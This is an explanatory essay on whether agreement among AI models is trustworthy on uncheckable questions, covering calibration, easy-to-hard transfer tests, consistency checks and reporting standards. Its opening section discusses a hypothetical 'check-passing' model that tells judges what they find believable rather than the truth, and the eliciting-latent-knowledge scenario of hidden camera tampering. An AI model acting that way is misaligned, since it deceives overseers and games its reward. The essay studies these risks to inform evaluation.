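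### Answers that pass checks

Companies train models partly by rewarding good answers. For mathematics, programming and resolved forecasts, software can check the answer against the truth. When nobody can check an answer, the reward has to depend on something else, such as whether a human or AI judge finds it convincing.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, explained in a 2020 essay why answers we can't check could be a serious problem. Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. It may have learned a lot about what she is thinking, because that helps it predict her words. We can check its predictions against what she says, but we can't check its answer to "Is Alice happy?" Christiano called facts like this *inaccessible information*.

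Now suppose we train the model to answer both kinds of question. We reward it for correct answers where we can check them, and for plausible, consistent answers where we can't. At least two policies, or ways of choosing answers, would do well:

- A *truthful* policy gives the model's best estimate of the true answer.
- A *check-passing* policy gives whatever answer will earn the highest reward.

If the checks are accurate, the truthful policy and the check-passing policy give the same answers to every checkable question, because the highest-scoring answer is the true one. A track record on those questions therefore can't show which policy a model has learned. The policies may differ on a question that can't be checked, such as whether Alice is happy. The truthful policy reports what the model has worked out about her, while the check-passing policy gives the answer that the judge will find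 most believable.

Christiano also gave a reason to expect the check-passing policy. To be truthful about Alice's feelings, a model needs a way to translate its internal picture of her into words. The check-passing policy only needs to predict how the judge will react, which a model that understands people can already do. If a true answer ever looks wrong to the judge, the check-passing policy will get the higher reward.

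*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a later report, replaces Alice with security cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show, and people use its predictions to choose a plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model could predict the footage perfectly without revealing the tampering.

People can also predict something accurately without knowing why it happens. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world where people have machine learning but haven't discovered Newton's laws. They could train a model to predict the planets' positions many days ahead, but the predictions alone wouldn't explain why the planets move as they do.

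Using several models doesn't necessarily help. Shulman's argument about rival groups' AIs holds for rigged answers, but models that have learned to pass checks could agree without any rigging. If judges at five companies find the same answer believable, all five models may learn to give it. Their agreement would then reflect what the judges believe, and might be strongest where a mistaken belief is most widespread.

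Christiano described his argument as informal and thought it might well have gaps. He pointed out, for example, that working out the truth and then deciding what to say takes more computation than reporting the truth, so suitable training might favour honesty. The argument shows that a model could have a perfect record on checkable questions and still answer the rest badly, but not how likely current models are to do so.

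### Whether the same skills serve both kinds

A natural reply is that models use the same reasoning on both kinds of question. A model needs to understand vaccines, immunity and human behaviour whether it is forecasting infections next winter or in 2040. Many questions never resolve only because nobody has paid for the experiment. It would be strange if a model reasoned well about a chemical reaction that a laboratory will run next month but badly about a similar one that no laboratory will ever run.

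Models often can't distinguish questions that someone will check from those that nobody will. If a check-passing model can't detect whether a question has an answer key, giving the true answer is safer. This argument is strongest for questions that go unanswered because of cost or delay. It is much weaker for "Is Alice happy?", because any model can recognize that nobody has the answer key.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. If forecasting skill carried over to long-term questions, the most accurate short-term forecasters might be expected to share a view about those risks. The result is only weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over, because the most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations and only 38 questions had resolved. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues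 (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate did little to bring the specialists and superforecasters closer together.

Better scores on ordinary resolved questions wouldn't show whether AI models are truthful or only good at passing checks, because both kinds of model would improve. A more useful test would use questions where the true answer differs from the believable one. Researchers could collect unpublished findings that contradict what most judges of AI answers believe, and see which a panel of models agrees with. A panel that usually agreed with the findings would probably be doing more than repeating what judges want to hear. If it usually agreed with the judges, it could be making an honest mistake, since their view may have been the reasonable one given the published evidence.

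Questions that resolve unexpectedly would be better evidence. Researchers could seal a panel's answers to questions that nobody expects to settle, then wait for a lost archive to turn up or a new instrument to make a measurement possible. If unanimous answers to the questions that then resolved were right as often as unanimous answers to ordinary resolved questions, the reply would have good support. The questions that resolved this way would still be a selective sample. Researchers with enough money could instead pick unsettled questions at random and fund the work needed to answer them. That would work for neglected experiments and for some questions that need rare expertise, but it could not establish how many people would have died in 2020 under a different policy.

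## Tests of whether measured reliability carries over to harder questions

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether a panel's reliability on easier questions carries over to harder ones. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the panel on questions that never resolve, which are a larger step away and where nobody can score it.

The most direct test has four steps:

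1. Fix the panel, the prompts and the rule for combining answers. Choose a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the panel's answers.
2. Count how often the consensus is right at each agreement level on the easier questions, and freeze those rates.
3. Put the harder questions to the panel while somebody else keeps the answer key. Use the frozen rates to give every consensus answer a probability.
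4. Open the key and compare those probabilities with the share of answers that were right.

A panel will usually be less accurate on the harder questions, but its frozen rates may still be correct. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways accuracy could fall from 90% to 71%.

| Questions | Share with a unanimous answer | Right when unanimous | Right when split | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
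| Easy | 80% | 97% | 60% | 90% |
| Hard, rates hold | 30% | 97% | 60% | 71% |
| Hard, rates fail | 80% | 74% | 60% | 71% |

In the second row, accuracy falls only because the models disagree more often. In the third, they agree as often as before, but 26 in every 100 unanimous answers are wrong, while a user relying on the frozen 97% would expect three.

Distinguishing a true rate of 85% from a frozen rate of 95% takes about 50 unanimous answers, and hard questions produce few of them. Liu's panel was unanimous on 16 of 60 AIME problems, so at that rate the test would need about 200 problems.

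Harder questions often differ from easier ones in subject or format too, so when measured reliability fails to carry over, the cause is difficult to identify. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes a way to isolate one change. Predictors of whether a program is correct are trained on programs in one language and tested on programs in another, using the same collection of problems. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes a test that calibrates on one of four question sets and applies that calibration to another, covering all twelve ordered pairs.

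### Measuring difficulty without circularity

The test needs a measure of difficulty other than disagreement within the panel, even though disagreement is an obvious sign of a hard question. If "hard" means that the models disagreed, no hard question has a unanimous answer, so the test can never show that the frozen rate for unanimous answers is wrong on hard questions.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) checked for a similar problem in single models. Each model answered a science question only if its uncertainty was below a cut-off. The researchers used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set a cut-off that would keep the error rate among answered questions under 10%, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10%.

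| Model | Same mix | Harder mix, difficulty from the model's own uncertainty | Harder mix, difficulty from another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The cut-off failed more often on the harder mix under either definition, so circularity changed the size of the effect but did not cause it. Separate cut-offs for each level of difficulty reduced the last column to between 2% and 7%. Setting these cut-offs requires known answers to hard questions, which someone with an uncheckable question lacks.

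Researchers can also estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of models outside the panel. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 models per question set, with a simpler form of item response theory than Jo and colleagues used. The accuracy of newer models, whose answers were not used in the estimates, also fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose.

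Using outside models to measure difficulty can bias the test in the opposite direction. If those models share the panel's misconceptions, they will fail the same questions, and the researchers will classify those questions as hard. The hard set will then contain unusually many unanimous mistakes, as Humanity's Last Exam does, and the frozen rates will look worse than they should.

Human error rates avoid both biases. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected official error rates for 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. But the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. When the models reasoned at length, human error rates explained only 18% of the variation in average model accuracy across questions. Two models could score nearly the same while one failed mostly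 where people fail and the other failed on questions people find easy.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, likewise found that the difficulty of questions for humans and the share of eight models that failed them had a correlation of only 0.35 on one mathematics test and 0.54 on another. A panel could therefore pass an easy-to-hard test based on human error rates because the questions that are hard for humans were not much harder for models.

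The time people need to solve a problem has the same weakness. For forecasts, the horizon is a convenient measure because anyone can read it off the question, but a longer horizon doesn't always make a question harder. An 80-year-old senator may or may not be alive in five years, but almost certainly won't be in fifty. Since every measure has some weakness, a result that holds under both human and outside-model difficulty would be more convincing than one that holds under only one of them.

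Bao and colleagues also reworded each problem seven times and measured how often a model's answers differed. Models changed their answers more often on problems that other models failed, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.56. The pattern persisted among problems that the model had originally answered correctly. Agreement therefore falls as questions get harder, at least within one model, and the frozen rates depend on this.

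### Liu's held-out test

Among studies of models from different companies, Liu's seems to have come closest to fixing a prediction method on some questions and testing it on others. Liu predicts consensus accuracy from the models' average accuracy, their error correlation, and a profile of how their wrong answers cluster. For each of the seven benchmarks, Liu repeated the prediction using a profile taken from the other six. The average error was 0.024, compared with 0.028 using each benchmark's own profile.

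The clustering of wrong answers seems fairly stable across subjects. But Liu measured accuracy and error correlation on the target benchmark, using its answer key. Those quantities are the most likely to change on harder questions, and nobody can measure them on questions that never resolve.

Liu's published results allow a rough version of the stricter test, which assumes a user measured the success rate of unanimous answers on MATH-500 and applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks.

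| Benchmark | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (source of the frozen rate) | 2 | 99.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0 | 100% |
| OlympiadBench | 27 | at most 94.8% |
| GPQA | 6 | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 143 | 70.2% |

The OlympiadBench figure is an upper limit. The consensus was right on 73.4% of the problems, so unanimous answers were right on at most 73.4% of all the problems and wrong on another 4%.

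OlympiadBench is the fairest comparison because it covers the same subject as MATH-500 at a higher level. The error rate of unanimous answers was at least ten times as high on OlympiadBench as on MATH-500. Grading errors could explain part of this difference, but for the frozen rate to be correct, about 24 of the 27 answers marked wrong would have to be right.

The fall on GPQA looks worse but is much less certain. The panel was unanimous on only 26 GPQA questions, and five of its six "mistakes" were the doubtful ones described earlier. If a stricter check accepted all five, 25 of the 26 answers would be right. A panel with a true rate of 99.5% would make at least one mistake in 26 answers about 12% of the time, so the frozen rate might still have held. The MMLU-Pro result has the grading problems described earlier.

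### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Before language models became common, machine-learning researchers studied how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without an answer key. In 2021 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained the same neural network twice with different random choices. They found the share of test images on which the two copies disagreed was close to each copy's error rate.

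Christina Baek and colleagues extended this idea in 2022 to data unlike the training data. When they plotted many networks' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old, the points often fell on a line. The agreement rates of pairs of networks, plotted the same way, fell on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no answer key, so a user can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. If pairs that agree on 90% of old images agree on 75% of new ones, a network that got 90% of the old images right should get about 75% of the new ones right.

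*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the method can work for large pretrained models, but only if researchers create the right kind of diversity among them. Starting each model's final layer from different random values was crucial. Someone who consults finished models from five companies cannot create diversity in this way.

The method estimates only average accuracy, so it doesn't show which answers to trust. It will also overestimate accuracy if models share more mistakes on the new questions. In the earlier three-model calculation, accuracy falls from 90% on easy questions to 40% on hard ones, but a typical pair's agreement rate falls only from 84% to 59%.

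*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies a related signal to individual answers, using a second model to measure how surprising the first model's answer is. On school arithmetic, the first model's accuracy differed by 50 percentage points between the fifth of answers with the strongest signal and the fifth with the weakest. The signal failed when the two models had similar gaps in knowledge or almost the same accuracy.

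### Moving a calibration curve to harder questions

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest easy-to-hard test of calibration in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They fitted isotonic curves to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and applied them unchanged to GSMHard, which contains similar problems with much larger numbers, so the change in difficulty didn't depend on any model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 35%, and Qwen3-4B's from 94% to 70%. The table shows the average calibration error on GSMHard.

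| Model | No correction | Curve from the easier problems | Curve from GSMHard itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |

The frozen curve removed only a third of Llama's error and about a ninth of Qwen's. Curves from GSMHard made both models' calibration much worse on the easier problems. Ma and colleagues recommend matching the calibration data to the target's difficulty whenever possible. Their confidence signal was the probability that one model assigned to the words of its answer, so a panel might do better.

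Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured how 11 models' stated confidence changes with difficulty on questions whose true probabilities are known. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and say how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The actual probabilities came from US life tables. On the one-year questions, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models tended to be underconfident.

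Overconfidence grew much more slowly with difficulty in models that reason before answering than in chat models. The researchers measured this growth on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does and 1 means that confidence doesn't fall at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, which means its confidence barely changed as questions got harder. Overconfidence on hard questions is therefore not inevitable, though the test covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

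These questions also show that forecasters can reasonably agree on an answer that is probably wrong. Five ideal forecasters would all name the same most likely age, and on a typical one-year question they would be wrong about nine times in ten. A user would need to see their probabilities to know how little to rely on the answer.

Training a model to state its confidence doesn't necessarily make that confidence reliable on harder questions either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined one such model, which was underconfident on MATH-500. But its average confidence was 23 points above its accuracy on a harder mathematics test and 52 points above it on general-knowledge questions unlike its training data.

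How well agreement predicts correctness may depend less on a question's difficulty than on the format of its answer. In all six combinations of model and prompt in Ding's audit, the models were less accurate on AIME than on GPQA, but agreement among a model's samples was a better guide to correctness on AIME. For example, gpt-4.1's majority answer was right on 17% of AIME questions and 48% of GPQA questions, but the rank correlation between its agreement and correctness was 0.31 on AIME and 0.20 on GPQA. As with voting, the likely reason is that AIME questions have many more possible wrong answers.

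Even a change of prompt can invalidate a frozen rule. Salem and colleagues set a cut-off for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, and 7.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they used the same cut-off on the same kind of questions with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. A panel's measured reliability therefore depends on its prompts as well as its models.

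### Conditional questions and simulated worlds

Conditional questions are a good test of whether reliability carries over, because adding a condition changes a question's form but can leave its subject and time horizon the same. For example, "Will the stock market crash next year?" and "If the Democrats win, will the stock market crash next year?" require much the same knowledge. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept.

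If models misread a conditional question in the same way, they could reach a confident but wrong consensus. Suppose the Democrats have a 40% chance of winning, and a crash has a 10% chance if they do. Asked for the chance of a crash if the Democrats win, a model that gives the chance of both events will answer 4% instead of 10%. Five models that make this mistake will agree exactly, and someone judging them by their record on ordinary questions would trust that answer too much.

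The experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected it to improve gradually. The institute was working on a new benchmark, with results due in a few months. The institute would have to publish each model's forecasts separately for the benchmark to test agreement as well as accuracy.

For causal questions, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, as a simulated world that researchers can replay. If war breaks out in 30% of the replays without a treaty and 20% of the replays with one, the treaty lowers the chance of war by 10 percentage points. With 1,000 replays of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points.

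Researchers could measure a panel's reliability on ordinary forecasts about *Freeciv*, freeze that estimate, and test whether it holds when the panel makes causal claims about the effects of decisions in the game. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and the real world. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but tests in a game may not expose some mistakes that the models share. For example, the models could all have learned the same wrong theory of inflation from economics articles, and testing them in *Freeciv* would not reveal it.

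### The missed forecast about AI

Reliability may sometimes fail to carry over for reasons that have little to do with difficulty as researchers would normally measure it. Top forecasters had put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 at 5%. That question had a short horizon and a clear resolution, so a test that sorted questions by horizon would have put it among the easier ones.

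Suppose someone thought it equally likely that events forecasters put at 5% in this field happen 5% of the time or 25% of the time. This one miss, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would raise the probability of the 25% rate to 83%. Even this overstates the evidence if people remember the forecast mainly because it failed. Alexander's long list of other forecasts that underestimated AI has the same weakness unless somebody chose the questions before they resolved. He also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

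A sealed set of 50 forecasts near 5% would be much more informative. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of six or more of the events happening would be less than 4%. If the true rate were 15%, that chance would be 78%. These figures assume the events are independent, which is doubtful for AI progress, because a single technical advance could make many of them happen at once.

### Do unanimous errors concentrate on the hardest questions?

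Models make more mistakes on hard questions by definition, so the important question for a panel is whether they agree on wrong answers more often than their lower accuracy would predict. Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and removed most of the correlation between models on one leaderboard, but they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers.

Liu's results hint at an excess of unanimous mistakes only on OlympiadBench, where the panel made 27 and the law predicts about 15. MATH-500 and AIME showed no excess. One benchmark that may have grading faults is not enough to show that capable models' unanimous errors concentrate on the hardest questions after accounting for difficulty. There is stronger evidence that frozen rates become too optimistic on harder questions, though most of it comes from the confidence of small single models.

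To determine whether measured reliability carries over to harder questions, researchers need the answers that several companies' models gave to each question, including the wrong ones, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the panel. *FORUM* (2026), which tests vision models on locating an object in a picture, comes close to meeting these requirements. Its answers were right 31% of the time when only one model gave them, 60% when two agreed and 85% when three did. The number of similar objects in the picture is a natural outside measure of difficulty, and the panel's advantage over a single model shrank when there were seven or more. Splitting the three success rates by that number would show whether they hold on harder pictures.

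Park and colleagues' exam questions would allow a similar test in mathematics. Researchers could fit the rates on the 148 questions that at most half of the candidates missed, then test them unchanged on the 78 that more than three-quarters missed. The panel would need weaker models, because Gemini 3 Pro missed only about two of the 339 questions. The hard set is also small, so even if the panel were unanimous on 40 of its questions and right every time, the true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

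The missing data for forecasts are each model's individual probabilities, sealed before the outcome is known and sorted by time horizon, subject and whether the question is conditional. Without them, nobody can tell whether close agreement among models' forecasts about AI progress deserves less trust than equally close agreement about elections.

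## What a measured track record supports for claims nobody can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who can't judge a subject could reasonably believe one expert over another. He considered five kinds of evidence, including credentials and signs of bias, and thought that track records might be the best. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, people without training can't check the calculation today, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether the eclipse happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge or methods that the novice lacks, because guesses would rarely succeed.

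The record also supports some claims that will never resolve. Suppose the astronomer says that an eclipse crossed an empty stretch of ocean in the year 1000. Nobody saw it, but she used the same calculation that worked for the other eclipses. Her record is much weaker evidence for her opinion about life around distant stars, which depends on different knowledge.

The proposal makes the same kind of inference about a panel of AI models. Suppose five models all say that rescuing the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 would not have kept US unemployment below 8%. With an invented track record, the argument is:

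1. When all five models agreed on resolved questions, they were right 95% of the time.
2. The claim about Lehman Brothers is like those questions in everything that affects the panel's reliability.
3. The claim therefore has about a 95% chance of being true.

A few hundred resolved questions can establish the first premise, but they include no claims like this one, so they can't establish the second, which I will call the *similarity premise*.

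### What each extra model adds

Goldman warned novices against simply counting experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. More generally, once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) / P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

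Suppose the first expert is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, which gives odds of 9 to 1. If a second, independent expert of equal skill agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But if the second expert agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement raises the odds only to 10.7 to 1, or 91%. If the two rates are equal, the second opinion adds no information.

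Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent agreement is not always worthless, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number. Jennifer Lackey argues that a person who relies on someone else may first check that the source is reliable, and that this check is itself evidence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts her examples but explains them differently. He argues that an extra opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had, but that it does count if the person giving it might have found a fault and disagreed.

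In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They all give the same answer, even if they have never met, so their unanimous verdict is only 90% likely to be right. Models from different companies could be in the same position if they learned the same method from similar text. Occasional disagreement wouldn't rule this out. In another example, a student copies a classmate's answer unless a die lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with her, but his answer adds no information to hers.

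The measured 95% already accounts for any mistakes the models shared on the resolved questions. But the models may share more mistakes on the new claim, so their dependence still casts doubt on the premise that the new claim is similar to those questions.

Judging that premise may take expertise. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices usually can't tell whether experts are suitably independent or whether a track record is relevant. If your new brake pads work well, you know that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a panel's record on unemployment forecasts could be irrelevant to the Lehman question. Asking the panel whether its record is relevant wouldn't solve this, because the user couldn't check that answer either.

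Relying on track records can also make experts less independent. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin repeatedly and could see how accurate the others' past predictions had been. When the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records, the community became less accurate than when they used only their own tosses, because they converged too early on the opinions of a few people. This is a reason not to let panel members consult whichever model has the best record, though it doesn't show that an outsider is wrong to use track records. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, compares this independence to a doctor's second opinion, which is more useful if the doctor sets the first diagnosis aside.

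### Stating how far the comparison might fail

Instead of simply accepting or rejecting the similarity premise, a user can state how badly it might fail. Let r be the measured success rate, and let the *sensitivity factor* k be the number of times higher the odds of a shared error are on the unchecked claim. Then

odds that the claim is true = [r / (1 − r)] / k

A 95% success rate means the odds of being right are 19 to 1. If the odds of error are five times higher on a new claim that nobody can check, the odds of being right fall to 3.8 to 1, a probability of about 79%.

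| Sensitivity factor | Measured rate 80% | Measured rate 95% | Measured rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 44% | 79% | 95% |
| 10 | 29% | 66% | 91% |
| 19 | 17% | 50% | 84% |

The factor can be large even if each change behind it is modest. Suppose the panel unanimously calls a claim true. The odds that it is wrong are

(false claims / true claims) × (chance that the panel accepts a false claim / chance that it accepts a true one)

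If half of the resolved claims were true but only a fifth of the unchecked ones are, the ratio of false to true claims rises from 1 to 4. If the panel is also twice as likely to accept a false claim among the unchecked ones, the odds that an accepted claim is true fall by a factor of 8, and 95% confidence becomes 70%.

The few real estimates of the factor are rough. Liu's published grades give a factor of at least 11 between MATH-500 and the harder OlympiadBench, but MATH-500 had so few unanimous errors that, by chance alone, the true factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 90. Nie and colleagues' screening gives a factor of about 3.6 between exam questions and the unsolved questions that people later checked, but it used AI judges rather than agreement among models that answered separately.

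A user who is unsure of the factor should average the resulting probabilities, not the factors. If 1, 5 and 19 seem equally plausible, a 95% success rate becomes 75%. Averaging the factors first would give 70%.

It may be easier to start from the decision. A user who would act only if the claim were at least 80% likely to be true needs odds of 4 to 1. A measured rate of 95% gives odds of 19 to 1, so the break-even factor is 19/4, or 4.75. The user then has to judge only whether the odds of a shared error are more than about five times what they were on the resolved questions.

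The user's other evidence limits how large a factor makes sense. In the example of the foundation and the common cold, the panel gave about a 7% chance that infections would halve by 2040. If its 7% forecasts have been well calibrated, multiplying the odds by a factor of 19 would raise that chance to 59%. But if only 5% of such ambitious health goals succeed, someone who ignored the panel would say 5%. The 59% would make sense only if there were reason to think that a low forecast from the panel was evidence of success.

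### Using hidden hard questions to limit the factor

For the Lehman question, a good comparison set would contain causal claims about economic policy. Researchers could ask the panel to predict the unpublished results of randomised trials of job programmes and benefits. They would seal the predictions until the results were published, then count how often the panel's unanimous answers were wrong.

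Suppose the models were unanimous on 200 of these questions and wrong on 20 of those. The odds of error would be 1 to 9, about 2.1 times the odds of 1 to 19 implied by the original 95% success rate. If that original rate was well established, researchers could be 95% confident, allowing for chance in the 200 questions, that the true factor was below about 3.1. At 3.1, confidence in a unanimous answer would be 86%.

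That limit applies to unpublished trials. It extends to the Lehman claim only if shared errors are no more likely there than in the trials, and a banking crisis differs from a job programme in many ways. Researchers could make the limit more believable by choosing questions that are harder than the target, such as trials whose results contradict most earlier papers. But they shouldn't choose questions *because* models failed them, since they could then make the factor almost as large as they liked.

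Several question sets of increasing difficulty would show whether the factor keeps growing. If it were 2 on the middle set and 4 on the hardest, a user might assume 8 for a claim that seemed even harder, but should say that this is an extrapolation. Even a very hard test would not rule out Christiano's worry that models may learn to give true answers only where someone can check them.

### Logical consistency

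Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether a model's answers obey rules that the true answers must obey. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

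The method found mistakes even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In chess positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4 was much less consistent as a forecaster. In about 11% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Prompting it to consider both versions together reduced this to 3% but did not make its forecasts more consistent on the other checks.

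*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ten rules and measured each violation by the profit it guarantees to someone betting against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. The guaranteed profit had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasters' Brier scores on some checks, especially those involving conditional probabilities, but was almost uninformative on others.

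This correlation helps a user choose between forecasters, but it doesn't show which forecasts to believe. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the system was designed to pass, but not on others, and they were no more accurate. The team has published 3,000 more checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency also predicts accuracy over several years.

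Consistency checks can expose a mistake that is hidden because the whole panel shares it. The five models that misread a conditional question gave a 4% chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win, instead of 10%. If the true chance is also 10% under the Republicans, the same mistake would lead to an answer of 6% for a Republican win. With a 40% chance of a Democratic win, those answers imply an overall chance of a crash of 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 6% = 5.2%. The models give 10% when asked for the overall chance directly, and the mismatch reveals the mistake.

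Both the individual models and the consensus need checking for consistency, because majority answers can contradict each other even when each model is consistent. Suppose one of three models accepts claims A and B, the second accepts only A, and the third accepts only B. The majority then accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B", so at least one of the consensus answers must be wrong.

Passing consistency checks is much weaker evidence of reliability than failing them is of unreliability. A forecaster that treated every event as a separate coin toss could satisfy the rules for opposites and conditional probabilities without using any information about the events. A panel whose answers followed from a mistaken theory of banking crises could also answer every question about Lehman Brothers consistently. Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting future models just because they pass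 simple checks.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median, did well in its test on questions that soon resolved. Karger and colleagues use a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century to explain when the method should work. In their example, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize.

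If everyone knows that one forecaster always works hard, answering carefully is the only strategy that remains stable, assuming careful forecasters expect one another to reach the same number. But if they all rely on the same mistaken study, they will reach the same wrong number and still win.

The method can also discourage a forecaster from using rare information. Someone who has read an important untranslated article may do better to ignore it, because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. A panel of five models would have a 59% chance of missing it, or higher if the models tended to miss the same things.

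In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a forerunner of the surprisingly popular rule. It collects the same answers and predictions, but uses them to score the respondents, who earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for the answer itself is

ln(actual share of respondents / predicted share)

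where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If an answer gets 20% of the votes and the mean prediction was 10%, the score is ln(2), or about 0.69. Under certain assumptions, including a large group with shared background beliefs, honest answers maximise a person's expected score if everyone else is honest too. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys.

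An honest respondent can still be wrong. If five models all give the same answer and all predict that everyone will, each scores ln(1/1) = 0 for that answer, so the truth serum can't distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge. Reciprocal scoring can't either, because it gives a unanimous panel full marks in both cases. Training models on either score could teach them to predict one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence even if they agreed more often.

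### What to report with a consensus

Readers told only that "five out of five models agree" can't judge either premise. Quoting the 95% success rate as the claim's probability is better, but it assumes a sensitivity factor of 1 without saying so. The table lists what a fuller report should include, with invented details for the Lehman question.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Exact model versions, and how and when the user chose them | Five models from five companies, chosen before scoring the comparison set |
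| Prompts | Full wording, settings, search access and the rule for combining answers | One prompt for all five, the same news search, no access to one another's answers |
| Sealed answers | Every answer, including refusals and errors, with a timestamp | Five said no; sealed on 3 March |
| Resolved comparison set | How the user chose the questions, results at this agreement level, a simple baseline and known differences from the claim | 190 of 200 unanimous answers right (95%, interval 91–97%); baseline 70%; forecasts, not causal claims |
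| Sensitivity factor | A range, the reasons for it and the resulting probabilities | 2 to 10, partly from hidden policy trials and partly a guess; 66–90% |
| Break-even factor | The factor at which the decision would change | 4.75, for a user who needs 80% confidence |

The user should fix the sensitivity range before seeing the panel's answer to the new claim. Otherwise, they could easily choose a small factor for a welcome answer and a large one for an unwelcome answer.
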